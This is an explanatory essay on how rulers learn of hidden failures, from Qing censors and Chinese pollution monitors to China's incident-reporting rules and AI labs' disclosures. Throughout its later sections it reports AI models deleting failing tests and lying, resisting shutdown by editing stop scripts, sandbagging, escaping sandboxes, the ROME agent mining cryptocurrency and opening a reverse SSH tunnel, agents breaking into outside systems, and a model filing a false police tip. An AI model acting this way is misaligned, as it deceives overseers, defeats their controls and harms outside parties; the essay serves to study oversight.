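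The emperors also tried to break up agreements between officials. The Jiaqing emperor noticed the same flattering phrase in letters from two officials in Hubei, concluded that they had been comparing notes, and reprimanded both. Emperors avoided posting former colleagues together. But the letters were hard to keep secret, because the ministers and clerks who helped with them could read them. For a time in the late eighteenth century, a powerful minister named Heshen insisted on seeing every letter before the emperor did, and concealment increased.

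### Inspectors

A ruler who distrusts written reports can send someone to inspect conditions in person. Qing emperors used imperial censors, who traveled through several provinces and reported directly to the throne. In 1738, one censor noticed flooding while passing through Xiong County. Miao and colleagues estimate that concealment of disasters fell by 20% where more censors were inspecting. Concealment was also less common when a disaster crossed a provincial border, and more common in remote provinces that few outside officials visited.

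Such visits would raise h, the chance that someone discovers a cover-up by the inspector at the leaking dam. The survey teams that reduced false growth figures in Chinese counties after 2009 also raised the chance of discovery.

Inspectors can be unreliable too. The censors could make accusations without naming a source, which led to many rumors, and factions at court used their reports to attack enemies. An inspector also has to recognize the problem. This would be harder in an AI laboratory than in a flooded field, because a visitor would see only people at desks and would have to know which records to ask for.

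### Complaints from the public

Petitions let citizens take complaints to higher authorities. The political scientist Martin Dimitrov spent about 15 years in archives studying how communist governments used them, mainly in China and Bulgaria. He chose Bulgaria partly because its communist government had ended, so he could follow its methods from start to finish.

In the interview *Martin Dimitrov on 'Dictatorship and Information'* (Marquis, 2023), Dimitrov distinguishes between information that a government extracts and information that people volunteer. People who know the police are watching may disguise their opinions, but someone who complains about unpaid wages wants the wages and has little reason to lie about them.

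Rulers can also learn from the number of complaints. A second interview, CACR's *Martin K. Dimitrov on China's Regime Resilience in Comparative Perspective* (2023), mentions a Bulgarian administrator who noticed that his region was sending very few complaints. He concluded that officials had either solved everyone's problems or lost everyone's trust. Xi Jinping's father also argued that more complaints were better. According to Dimitrov, complaints fell in China and Eastern Europe before the protests of 1989.

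Petition rates in China have been falling again, even though complaining has become much easier. By 2023, people submitted more than half of petitions online in most provinces. Dimitrov argues that people stop petitioning because officials seldom respond. He observes that protests had been increasing over the same period, which suggests that the decline doesn't reflect fewer grievances.

Petitioners often have to send their complaints through the offices they are complaining about, or through neighboring ones. The propaganda department whose emails leaked in 2014 was supposed to pass citizens' complaints upward, but it left out many of those against its own prefecture. Petitions are also limited to what the public can see. Residents can complain about smog, but they would not know if a model in a state laboratory had deleted some tests and lied about it.

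### A threat to tell superiors

A channel to higher officials can affect local officials even when nobody uses it. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, tested this by inventing a man and posting his request for help on government web forums in 2,103 Chinese counties. In the post, he said that he and his wife had lost their jobs, that his mother was ill and his son was in school, and that a residents' committee had refused him *dibao*, a minimum-income benefit.

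They randomly assigned each county either the plain request or a version with an added threat or claim. In one version, he ended by warning that he would "have to report it to upper-level government officials". In another, he hinted that he and others in the same position might act together, and in a third, he said that he was a loyal, long-standing party member.

| Version of the request | Counties that replied | Counties that replied publicly |
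|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 32% | 21% |
| Threat to tell superiors | +8 points | +5 points (not significant) |
| Threat of collective action | +10 points | +10 points |
| Claim of party loyalty | +4 points (not significant) | +4 points (not significant) |

County officials evidently worried about what their superiors might hear. Threatening collective action had a slightly larger effect on replies than threatening to complain to superiors, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

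The experiment does not show that superiors learned anything, since a county may answer quickly to keep a complaint from reaching them. Chen and colleagues also measured written replies, not whether anyone received the benefit. The request accused nobody of wrongdoing, and an official who could lose his job over a complaint might respond to the same threat by intimidating the person who made it.

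### Letting journalists investigate

A ruler needs competent officials but cannot easily see who is doing a good job. A freer press can expose bad officials without the ruler having to inspect anything, but citizens learn about them too and may turn against the ruler. Egorov and Sonin, who also modeled rulers' choice of advisers, analyzed this trade-off with Sergei Guriev in 2009.

In a made-up example, a freer press improves local government enough to be worth 5 to the ruler each year, but raises the yearly chance of losing power by one percentage point. If power is worth 300, the expected loss from the added risk is 3, so the ruler gains by allowing the press more freedom. If oil raises the value of power to 900, the expected loss is 9, and the ruler does better not to allow it. Oil revenue also makes the ruler less dependent on competent officials. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin found that countries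 with more oil tended to have less free media, especially if they were not democracies.

China's central government has at times let journalists investigate local officials while protecting national leaders. In Peter Lorentzen's 2014 model of this practice, the government allows more of this reporting when society is calm and less when discontent is high. The ruler therefore learns least from journalists during unrest, when it would be most useful to know which officials are making people angry.

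Dimitrov doubts that rulers value this channel much. He argues in the interview with Marquis that free media, competitive elections and protests inform citizens as well as the ruler, and citizens can use the information to organize. Communist governments have therefore preferred sources that only insiders can read.

### Classified news and the secret police

One such source is the internal reference bulletin, a classified news report for officials. Journalists write these reports after investigating events or monitoring social media, and some reach the top leadership. Dimitrov treats this classified journalism as one of three main channels of information in communist states, along with the secret police and the party itself, whose members are spread throughout society. Nearly every autocracy has secret police, but he finds that classified journalism exists only in communist ones.

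The archives contain surprisingly frank reports by officials who never expected outsiders to read them. These officials wrote openly about public discontent and how poorly they could measure it, which is good evidence that bad news could travel upward. But the archives cannot show what reporters and police officers, who had bosses and careers of their own, decided to leave out.

Leaders learned to distrust good news. A former employee of a Bulgarian polling center told Dimitrov that its surveys found 90–92% agreement with official policy. The center warned the leaders that the figure could not be true, but they already knew. According to CACR, insiders in such governments paid more attention to signs of opposition because they assumed people exaggerated their support.

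Dimitrov argues that communist governments at least partly solved the dictator's information problem, and points out that they have lasted longer on average than other kinds of autocracy. Their survival is rather weak evidence for his argument, because in the model by Gehlbach and colleagues, a very repressive ruler can stay in power without knowing how popular he is. China's communist government also survived the famine of 1959–61, when its leaders badly misjudged the harvest.

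Information did not always save these governments, either. Dimitrov thinks Eastern Europe's communist leaders knew how unhappy people were in 1989 but could no longer do much about it. People had lost much of their fear, and in Bulgaria soldiers might have refused an order to drive tanks against protesters.

Rulers also built these channels to find discontent. A police informer in a laboratory would probably notice an engineer criticizing the party, but could easily miss the significance of a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

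### Automatic pollution monitors

A more radical solution is to use sensors, which can take measurements without relying on officials' reports. Before 2013, Chinese cities collected their own air pollution data and sent it to the central government, which did not check it. A city could leave out the worst hours or submit a lower number. In 2008 the American embassy in Beijing began publishing its own hourly readings, which were typically higher than the official ones, and public doubts about the official data grew.

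The government then connected the monitoring stations to a national network that published readings every hour. Officials in Beijing could compare nearby stations and investigate any that disagreed. A city also needed 20 hours of data to report a daily average, up from 12, so it had less freedom to drop hours with bad readings.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied 654 stations in 123 cities. Each city switched to the new system on a particular day. The air should not suddenly get dirtier that day, so a jump in the reported figures indicates how much the old figures understated pollution.

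Reported levels of PM10, a measure of small particles in the air, jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic meter and stayed higher. The jump was 35% of the average level recorded after the change, so the old figures had apparently omitted about a third of the pollution. Stations used the same instruments to measure PM10 before and after, and satellite measurements showed no jump, so neither new equipment nor dirtier air explains the increase.

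The under-reporting was widespread. *Automating air pollution monitoring* (American Economic Association, 2022) estimated the change for each city separately and found that reported pollution rose in more than 70% of them after monitoring was automated. Under-reporting was generally worse in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, which suggests that the public noticed the new figures.

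Officials soon found ways to lower the sensors' readings. Some sprayed water near the stations to remove particles from the air. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, removed it when the readings became suspiciously low, and put it back when pollution rose.

In 2016 the environment ministry took the monitoring stations away from the cities and hired six private companies to run them. It paid the companies' operating costs so that they would not depend on local governments. But a city could still hire the same company for other work. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, find that cities became 16.6 percentage points more likely to have given such a contract to the company running their monitors, from a base of 12.5%. Cities did this only when their leaders were still young enough to be promoted.

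After these contracts, the stations reported cleaner air, but satellite measurements did not change. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that collusion undid 65–130% of the improvement from the 2016 reform in the affected cities. Anything above 100% would mean those cities ended up worse off than before the reform. Local governments also took fewer actions against polluting firms within 15 kilometers of a station, which suggests that false readings relieved them of pressure to clean the air.

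Automation still made the figures much more accurate than in 2012. It also made cheating easier to detect, because researchers could compare thousands of readings with satellite data. But people had to maintain the sensors, and officials could bribe or pressure them, much as they had pressured the people who used to record the numbers.

### The hospital system that nobody used

China had tried something similar with diseases. After SARS, the central government spent 730 million yuan building a direct reporting system for hospitals, but Miao and colleagues note that it went unused at the start of Covid-19.

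The system removed several people from the reporting chain, but the first person still decided whether to report a problem. If a chain has five hand-offs that each succeed 80% of the time, a direct line that removes the last four raises the chance that a warning arrives from 33% to 80%. But if the first person sends only one warning in ten, a direct line can't deliver more than 10% of them.

Nobody has to decide whether a smoggy hour deserves a report from an air monitor, because engineers have already defined PM10 and built an instrument to measure it. Reporting a familiar disease is fairly similar, because the doctor can use a laboratory test to determine which disease to enter.

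In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan had several patients with severe pneumonia and puzzling lab results. Before they could report a new disease, someone had to judge that the cases were related and that no known illness explained them. The reporting system had a category for pneumonia of unknown cause. But a hospital that used it would in effect announce a possible outbreak, and local officials would know which hospital it was, so doctors faced much the same choice as the dam inspector.

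Local officials could also influence this judgment before it was recorded. A mayor who wants a lower pollution reading has to tamper with a machine or corrupt the company that runs it, but with an unfamiliar disease, a superior can simply ask the hospital to wait for more evidence. In the first day or two, this may be reasonable advice.

An AI development program would have problems of both kinds. Software can log every attempt by a model to open a forbidden file, because someone has listed those files in advance. Defining every way a model might deceive its developers is much harder, so unfamiliar cases would still depend on an engineer's judgment and willingness to report them.

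### What fear does to the data

*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Farrell 2023) explains why rulers can't easily bypass intermediaries by watching everyone directly. Authoritarian governments want to stop their opponents from organizing, and they also want to know what people think. Punishing criticism helps with the first aim but leaves them with less criticism to learn from.

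The political scientist Eddie Yang argues that the more a government represses people, the less useful information their words contain, and the worse an AI system trained on those words will perform. Yang called this the "digital dictator's dilemma" in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* A later version, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, calls it the "authoritarian data problem".

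Suppose that 1,000 people dislike a new policy. Perhaps 900 say nothing online, 90 make a joke that only their friends understand, and 10 criticize it openly before censors delete their posts. A model trained on what remains would see almost no opposition, and would have few examples of what opposition looks like. (The numbers are hypothetical.)

Yang tested the idea with 10 million posts from Weibo, the Chinese social network, and a model that a Chinese social media company used to identify politically sensitive posts. The model was less accurate where censorship had been heavier, and its accuracy fell further during crises, when people spoke more openly than usual. Adding more censored posts barely helped, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China's censors did not control, improved the results significantly, so a repressive government can benefit from free speech elsewhere.

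Foreign data has limits, though. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, points out that people inside China use puns and coded phrases that seldom appear on foreign platforms, and that companies still need human censors for ambiguous cases. Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist who hopes censorship will fail, but protesters illustrated the difficulty in 2022 by holding up blank sheets of paper, which contained no text for a filter to detect.

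Language models have improved greatly since Yang's experiment. A current one could probably interpret many jokes that older filters could not, but it still cannot detect complaints that people never write down. Yang also measured how well AI could censor posts, which is only an indirect test of how well a ruler understands the public.

Better models do not remove the problem of rare events, either. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) consider a 99% accurate system looking for threats when one person in 10,000 is a threat. Among a million people, it would correctly flag about 99 of the 100 real threats and wrongly flag about 10,000 other people, so only about 1% of its alarms would be genuine. A security service would have to investigate all of them or risk missing real threats.

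Officials can distort these systems too. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that local officials may suppress alerts when their leaders want stability and exaggerate threats when their leaders want vigilance. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned bank customers' Covid health codes red, falsely marking them as health risks, to stop them from traveling to a protest about frozen deposits.

Watching the staff of an AI laboratory would probably do similar harm. An engineer who is worried about a model will often message a colleague about it before making a formal report. If the engineer knows that security officers read those messages, it is safest to write nothing, and the leader loses one of the earliest signs that something is wrong.

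## Where AI failures are reported in China

China's main incident-reporting rule covers computer networks in general and is mostly suited to hacking and data leaks. Newer documents describe deceptive and disobedient AI models quite accurately, but the most detailed of them is only guidance. An engineer who finds such a model in late 2026 can report it in several places but probably isn't legally required to.

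### Deadlines for cybersecurity incidents

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued binding measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents in September 2025, effective November 1. According to China Law Library's English translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, the measures apply to anyone who owns or manages a network in China or provides services through one. That would include almost any AI laboratory.

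An operator that becomes aware of an incident has to grade it on a four-level scale and report it if it falls in the top three levels. The deadline depends on who the operator is:

| Operator | First report goes to | Deadline | Deadline for passing it to the national level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | The responsible cybersecurity agency and the police | 1 hour | 30 minutes, for the two highest levels |
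| Central government bodies and their affiliates | The parent body's own cyberspace office | 2 hours | 1 hour, for more serious incidents |
| Everyone else | The provincial cyberspace agency | 4 hours | 1 hour |

A serious incident at a private company should therefore reach the national regulator within five hours of the company noticing it, and one at a ministry's laboratory within three hours.

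An operator that does not yet understand what happened can send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours. (Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, gives 72 hours for the full report.) Sending the basic facts first would suit AI failures, since it may take weeks to find out why a model did something. But within 30 days of resolving the incident, the operator must also send an analysis that covers who was liable, and whoever writes the first report knows this.

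The threshold for reporting is high. Inside Privacy gives two examples from the lowest level that an operator must report: a leak of personal information about at least a million people, and direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

Operators who break the rules face penalties. If a late, incomplete or false report causes significant harm, the penalties are heavier for both the organization and the people responsible. Officials who fail to pass reports on are also accountable. An operator or responsible person who took proper steps to prevent, report or limit an incident may get a reduced penalty or none. The dam inspector's case suggests a similar approach, in which a ruler punishes concealment and makes it safer to come forward. However, concealing a near miss would not bring the heavier penalties, because they require significant harm.

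Under the measures, a ministry's AI laboratory reports incidents first to the ministry's own cyberspace office. The ministry may have promised the leadership good results, and it does not have to pass on the mildest reportable incidents. The measures leave incidents involving state secrets to separate guidelines from the relevant agency. A state program to build frontier AI would probably be at least partly secret, so the measures' deadlines might not apply to much of its work.

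### The amended Cybersecurity Law

The measures rest partly on the Cybersecurity Law, which China amended in October 2025, effective January 1, 2026. The law already required network operators to keep an emergency plan and report incidents that endangered cybersecurity. It sets no deadline in hours and leaves the details to other rules.

The amendment raised the fines. Under the old version, an ordinary operator that neglected these duties could be fined up to 100,000 yuan, and the manager directly responsible up to 50,000 yuan, according to the Beijing police's penalty guide, *违反《中华人民共和国网络安全法》处罚裁量基准*. Inside Privacy reports that the most serious violations can now cost an organization 10 million yuan and an individual 1 million.

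The amendment also added the law's first article on AI. It commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethics guidelines, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety oversight. AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the safety organization Concordia AI, concludes that the article creates no new binding obligations for developers.

An older provision that requires operators to record network activity and security incidents, and to keep the network logs for at least six months, may be more useful. These logs exist whether or not anyone reports a problem, though they would not necessarily show that a model had deleted tests and then lied about it.

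### Guidance and rules on AI

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published guidelines on AI emergencies on September 22, 2025. In them, the committee tells AI service providers to prepare response teams, escalation procedures and drills, monitor their models, and notify regulators of significant incidents. The guidelines themselves carry no penalties.

The guidelines cover harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks. An incident's severity depends on the importance of the affected service or data, the business losses and the harm to society. AI Safety in China notes that the guidelines do not mention loss of control, though a company could use the same teams and procedures to handle it.

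Rules on AI agents, which are systems that can plan tasks and carry them out with software tools, followed in 2026. Zhao's *China's new AI rules* lists them among three regulatory developments of July 2026, with the others covering ethics and human-like AI. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) describes their aim as keeping users in charge of what agents do. It is unclear whether the rules require anyone to report an agent's misbehavior to the state, or what the penalty for not reporting would be.

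The rules on ethics review are clearer, and they cover research. On April 2, 2026, the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued measures requiring universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees, which review projects before they begin. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that an earlier draft had required a committee only "where conditions permit". Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. An engineer could take a worrying result to the committee, but it mainly approves plans, and the institution under review sets it up.

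TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the fullest official account of how models misbehave. It lists models that break rules to finish a task, acquire permissions and outside resources without authorization, deceive their testers, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. The committee released it on September 14 under the internet regulator's guidance, as the successor to version 2.0, which included "one-click control."

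A separate box describes some models that refused to shut down and edited or disabled the script that was supposed to stop them. Others recognized a test, deliberately performed worse and covered it up. Models have also escaped isolation and broken into real outside systems to improve their test scores. TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports. It may also have had confidential reports, but the cases it printed were already public.

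The framework is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, explains in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview, that regulators can still judge a company against it when they supervise it. A company that ignored the framework might therefore have to explain why after an accident.

TC260's principles are also in tension. It calls innovation the first priority and wants regulators to leave room for mistakes, but it also wants monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems that keep AI under human control. Tolerance for mistakes could help with reporting if it covers the people who admit them.

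In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), from the state media outlet 央广网, a researcher at an institute that helped prepare the framework describes a plan to check companies by combining their self-assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. An official from the internet regulator's data and technology center admits in the same report that routine professional testing of safety guardrails is still missing.

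### A model that misbehaves in training

Suppose the model that deleted the failing tests was still in training. It ran inside a laboratory, the engineer restored the tests from the backup, and nobody outside noticed anything. The rules would probably apply as follows:

| Rule | Binding? | Why it probably does not require a report |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting measures | Yes | An incident has to harm networks, systems or data and adversely affect the country, society and the economy |
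| Cybersecurity Law | Yes | The duty covers incidents that endanger cybersecurity, and the AI article adds nothing to it |
| Emergency guidelines | No | They concern companies providing a service, and this kind of failure is not on their list |
| Rules on AI agents | Unclear | Their aim is to protect users' control, and a model in training has no users |
| Ethics review measures | Yes | The committee reviews the project before it starts |
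| Framework 3.0 | No | It describes the behavior exactly but cannot oblige anyone to report it |

The laboratory probably has no duty to tell the state. A lawyer could argue that deleting tests harms data, but restoring them took minutes and the deletion did not harm the economy.

If the model had instead used the laboratory's processors for its own purposes, the cost might eventually reach the 5 million yuan in the example. At an assumed price of 20 yuan per processor-hour, the model would have to use 1,000 processors for more than ten days. If the model had escaped and leaked a million people's records, the laboratory would have to report within hours, but the leader would hear about it only after the harm had occurred.

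This gap follows from how China regulates AI. According to AI Safety in China's summary of a *Science* article by Chinese legal experts, two of them from Alibaba and DeepSeek, the rules focus on companies that provide AI services and exempt scientific research. The exemption is sensible for most research, and a duty to report every odd result would overwhelm the regulator. But loss of control could begin in a model the public has never used, and the experts suggest more caution with frontier models.

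The government could learn of a failure even without a duty to report it. Officials can ask a laboratory what it has found, and a state laboratory would have superiors entitled to an answer. But they would have to know what to ask, because a laboratory could accurately answer a vague question about safety by describing how it filters harmful content.

### What an employee gets for reporting

An engineer whose laboratory does not report a failure could, in principle, bypass it and go directly to the regulator. The incident measures encourage individuals to report major incidents, and the regulator takes reports through a hotline (12387), a website and email.

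However, the measures contain no ban on firing an employee who reports an employer, no promise to keep the caller's name secret and no reward. Their leniency is for operators and people responsible for an incident, so it would help an engineer mainly if the engineer was partly to blame. It is unclear whether another Chinese law would protect this engineer.

In the dam inspector's inequality, the reasons to speak were a reward for being right (b) and a punishment for hiding a real danger (d). These rules provide neither for a harmless failure in training. The left side is then zero however likely the danger is, and an engineer who thinks only about the next promotion will never report the failure. Conscience or professional pride might still lead someone to report it, and a superior might later punish silence even without a rule.

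Engineers in a secret program could also be committing an offense just by describing a model to a hotline operator, much as doctors risked prosecution for warning the public about SARS. The operator, who presumably receives mostly reports of hacked servers, would then have to recognize that a model lying about deleted tests deserved attention.

### ROME

Researchers at a laboratory affiliated with Alibaba have nevertheless published a failure of this kind. They were developing an experimental agent called ROME and tools for training similar agents. One tool was a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent could act without affecting real systems. Another trained the agent through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions.

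According to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, the first sign of trouble came when Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. The violations included attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

ROME had used graphics processors meant for its own training to mine cryptocurrency. It had also opened a "reverse SSH tunnel" from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which is an outgoing connection that lets an outside computer in past a firewall that blocks incoming traffic. The researchers had not prompted ROME to do either, and its assigned task did not require them.

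The researchers think the behavior was a side effect of reinforcement learning. It is unclear why ROME started mining in particular, though its training data may have included examples of it. The team tightened the restrictions on ROME and changed its training to prevent a repeat.

The paper appeared on December 31, 2025. Live Science does not date the incident, which could have happened weeks or many months earlier. No report to the Chinese government is publicly known. The incident measures may not have required one, since nobody has described damage to outsiders or losses near 5 million yuan.

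The firewall worked much like the automatic pollution monitors, and its record came from cloud security rather than from the people training the model. But it detected ROME only because mining and tunneling produce unusual network traffic.

The publication of the ROME incident is evidence that Chinese researchers can disclose an embarrassing failure, but it is weaker evidence about what engineers in a state program would do. ROME was an experimental model, the team had a fix to report along with the problem, and no minister had promised the country's leader that ROME would succeed. Nobody outside these laboratories knows how many similar incidents went unpublished.

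### What other researchers and companies disclose

Chinese researchers, including some who work for the state, also publish alarming results from deliberate tests. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab put 21 models into situations where copying themselves might seem useful, such as when someone was reducing their computing resources. More than half showed a tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication, according to AI Safety in China.

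A team from a Beijing university and the state-owned company China Mobile tested ten leading models on tasks that the models could complete only by doing something malicious. Eight misbehaved more than 65% of the time. Some agents that expected to be shut down falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. Models with stronger reasoning did no better overall, but they tended to break the rules openly and justify doing so instead of using deception.

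These papers show that the subject is not taboo in China. However, a finding about ten models, like an earthquake warning, embarrasses nobody in particular. A report that one laboratory's model hides what it does would embarrass the head of that laboratory.

Companies publish much less about the safety of specific products. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarizes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The researchers could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, and only nine of those results were available by launch. They found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

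The main limit of this count is that it covers only what companies made public. Companies may have tested many more models privately, and a company could in theory report everything to regulators confidentially while publishing nothing. SemiAnalysis also started the count in 2021, long before anyone worried much about agents, and gave minor releases the same weight as flagship models. People in the Chinese industry say their systems are not yet advanced enough to pose the risks that American companies describe. If they are right, that may explain some of the lack of public reporting.

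DeepSeek does not appear to have published a policy on what findings would make it stop a model or alert the government. But *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes a DeepSeek paper that calls the behavior of agents "untrustworthy". Liang Wenfeng, the company's founder and chief executive, co-wrote the paper, so DeepSeek's leadership is evidently aware of the problem.

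In September and October 2026, AI Safety in China covered two visible steps by other companies, a new safety department at ByteDance and the staged release of a model called GLM-5.3. A safety department could give engineers a shorter route for reporting failures to the chief executive, but it could also become as dependent on its bosses as the propaganda department in the leaked emails.

Outsiders catch some failures that companies do not announce. Thorbecke reports that Frontier Security, an American firm, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in a sandbox during a cybersecurity test. Concordia AI, which runs a platform that independently evaluates frontier models, reported in its August 2026 update that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Such tests give the government information that has not passed through the developer.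 But independent testers generally cannot examine a model until its developer gives people access, and the most worrying behavior may appear before then.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, after a three-day summit in Washington, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House called the technology "super intelligence" and said both leaders had agreed on the term. Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) points out that neither government agreed to slow development.

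The governments have not publicly defined an incident or set a deadline for reporting one or a penalty for failing to report one. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that China's record of the meeting adds little. It is unclear whether the channel is operating yet.

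Governments also have to be willing to use a crisis line. Thorbecke recalls that when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States in 2023, the Pentagon tried to reach Beijing on one, and China declined the call. She adds that a crisis line helps only after something has gone wrong, and suggests that companies and researchers exchange information directly.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can evaluate models, decide what is serious and authorize a response. Neither president can warn the other about a failure that no one has reported to him. If, for example, one in three warnings from Chinese laboratories reached the leader and he shared half of those, Washington would hear of one in six. American warnings have to come from private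 companies, which have their own reasons for delay.

The channel could also let China's leaders learn about their own country's models from a foreign government. Suppose the outside computer at the end of ROME's tunnel had belonged to an American company, which noticed the connection and told the US government. Washington could have raised the matter with Beijing before anyone at the laboratory had reported it. This only works if the model reaches a computer in the other country, so Washington would have nothing to report about a model that lied to its developers but never connected to a computer outside the laboratory.

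## How AI failures are reported by private labs in democracies

Employees in democracies also keep bad news from their bosses, even though the worst a boss can usually do is fire them. Any effect of dictatorship on upward reporting therefore adds to a problem that ordinary companies already have.

### Silence in ordinary companies

*Organizational Silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) describes companies where most employees know about a problem but hardly anyone mentions it to management. It attributes this silence to managers who dislike criticism and assume they know best. Their employees come to believe that speaking up is dangerous, pointless or both. Even someone who would accept the risk may stay silent if they think speaking up is pointless, because few people want to lose a promotion over a warning that changes nothing.

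Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees in fields such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals, and 85% remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Their most common reason was fear of being seen as complainers or troublemakers. The study is small and counts anyone who felt this way even once, so it doesn't show how many serious warnings go unreported.

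Detert and Edmondson (2011) find that employees also follow unspoken rules, such as having solid data or a solution before speaking and never bypassing their boss. An engineer who has seen a model lie once, can't reproduce it and doesn't know how to fix it would break the first rule by mentioning it.

### The Challenger launch

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast was for a freezing night, and the engineers thought the cold would make the rubber rings in the boosters' joints seal too slowly to hold back the hot gas inside. They recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch, when gas had leaked past the seals.

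Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected strongly, and one said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about half an hour. During the break, a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation without giving the engineers a vote. The Marshall managers did not mention the dispute to the more senior officials who approved the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

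The engineers had a stronger case than they presented. Their charts covered only flights with damaged seals, one of them in warm weather, so temperature did not appear to matter much. A presidential commission later included the flights with undamaged seals and found that seals had been damaged on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the NASA managers who approved the launch broke no rules. They had seen damaged booster seals on several flights that ended safely, and gradually came to regard the damage as normal. Staff at an AI lab whose models misbehave every week could get used to the misbehavior in the same way.

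Unlike the officials in Wuhan, the engineers told their superiors clearly and in time. Even though NASA's managers had no secret police to fear, the warning failed at the next two hand-offs, much as the warnings about the Soviet RBMK reactor did.

The aftermath of the Challenger accident was very different from that of Chernobyl. Within two weeks, The New York Times published internal NASA documents about the shuttle's seals. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager, volunteered to the commission investigating the accident that his company had first recommended against launching. Thiokol took McDonald and Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who had objected, off their usual work. After members of Congress protested, the company put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. The commission published its findings in June 1986, just over four months after the accident. The Soviet investigation that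 examined the reactor's design in comparable detail came out almost five years after Chernobyl.

### Three incidents in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the leading American AI companies. In the summer of 2026, models that they were training or testing acted on real systems belonging to other people:

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI agents | OpenAI agent | Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 |
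| Event | July | June 19 | July 18 |
| First detection | Warning signs in late May, then an alert on June 27 | By August 12 | September 28 |
| Who detected it | OpenAI staff saw the early signs, and Hugging Face noticed the break-in | OpenAI's security team | Anthropic |
| Notice to those affected | July | September 10 | October 7 |
| Publication | July 21 | By September 24 | October 9 |

About a month before the June 27 alert, an OpenAI team saw agents communicating in an unexpected way and reaching the internet without permission, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). When a security tool raised the alert, the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI has since written that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

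OpenAI learned almost by accident that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials it had found during its investigation. Hugging Face had already canceled them because they had been used in the attack. OpenAI later published a technical report, which includes a plan to centralize its handling of incidents.

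The Medicare case took much longer. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents the government released to parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12, after searching billions of old training and evaluation runs. It told the agency responsible on September 10, by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff there opened the email about 36 hours later and spent several days checking it.

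The company took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 to tell anyone affected. After its email arrived, the news took nine days to pass through a democratic government to the prime minister's office. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech at the UN and complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the delay.

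In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had told Claude to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. Claude submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description. The police website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

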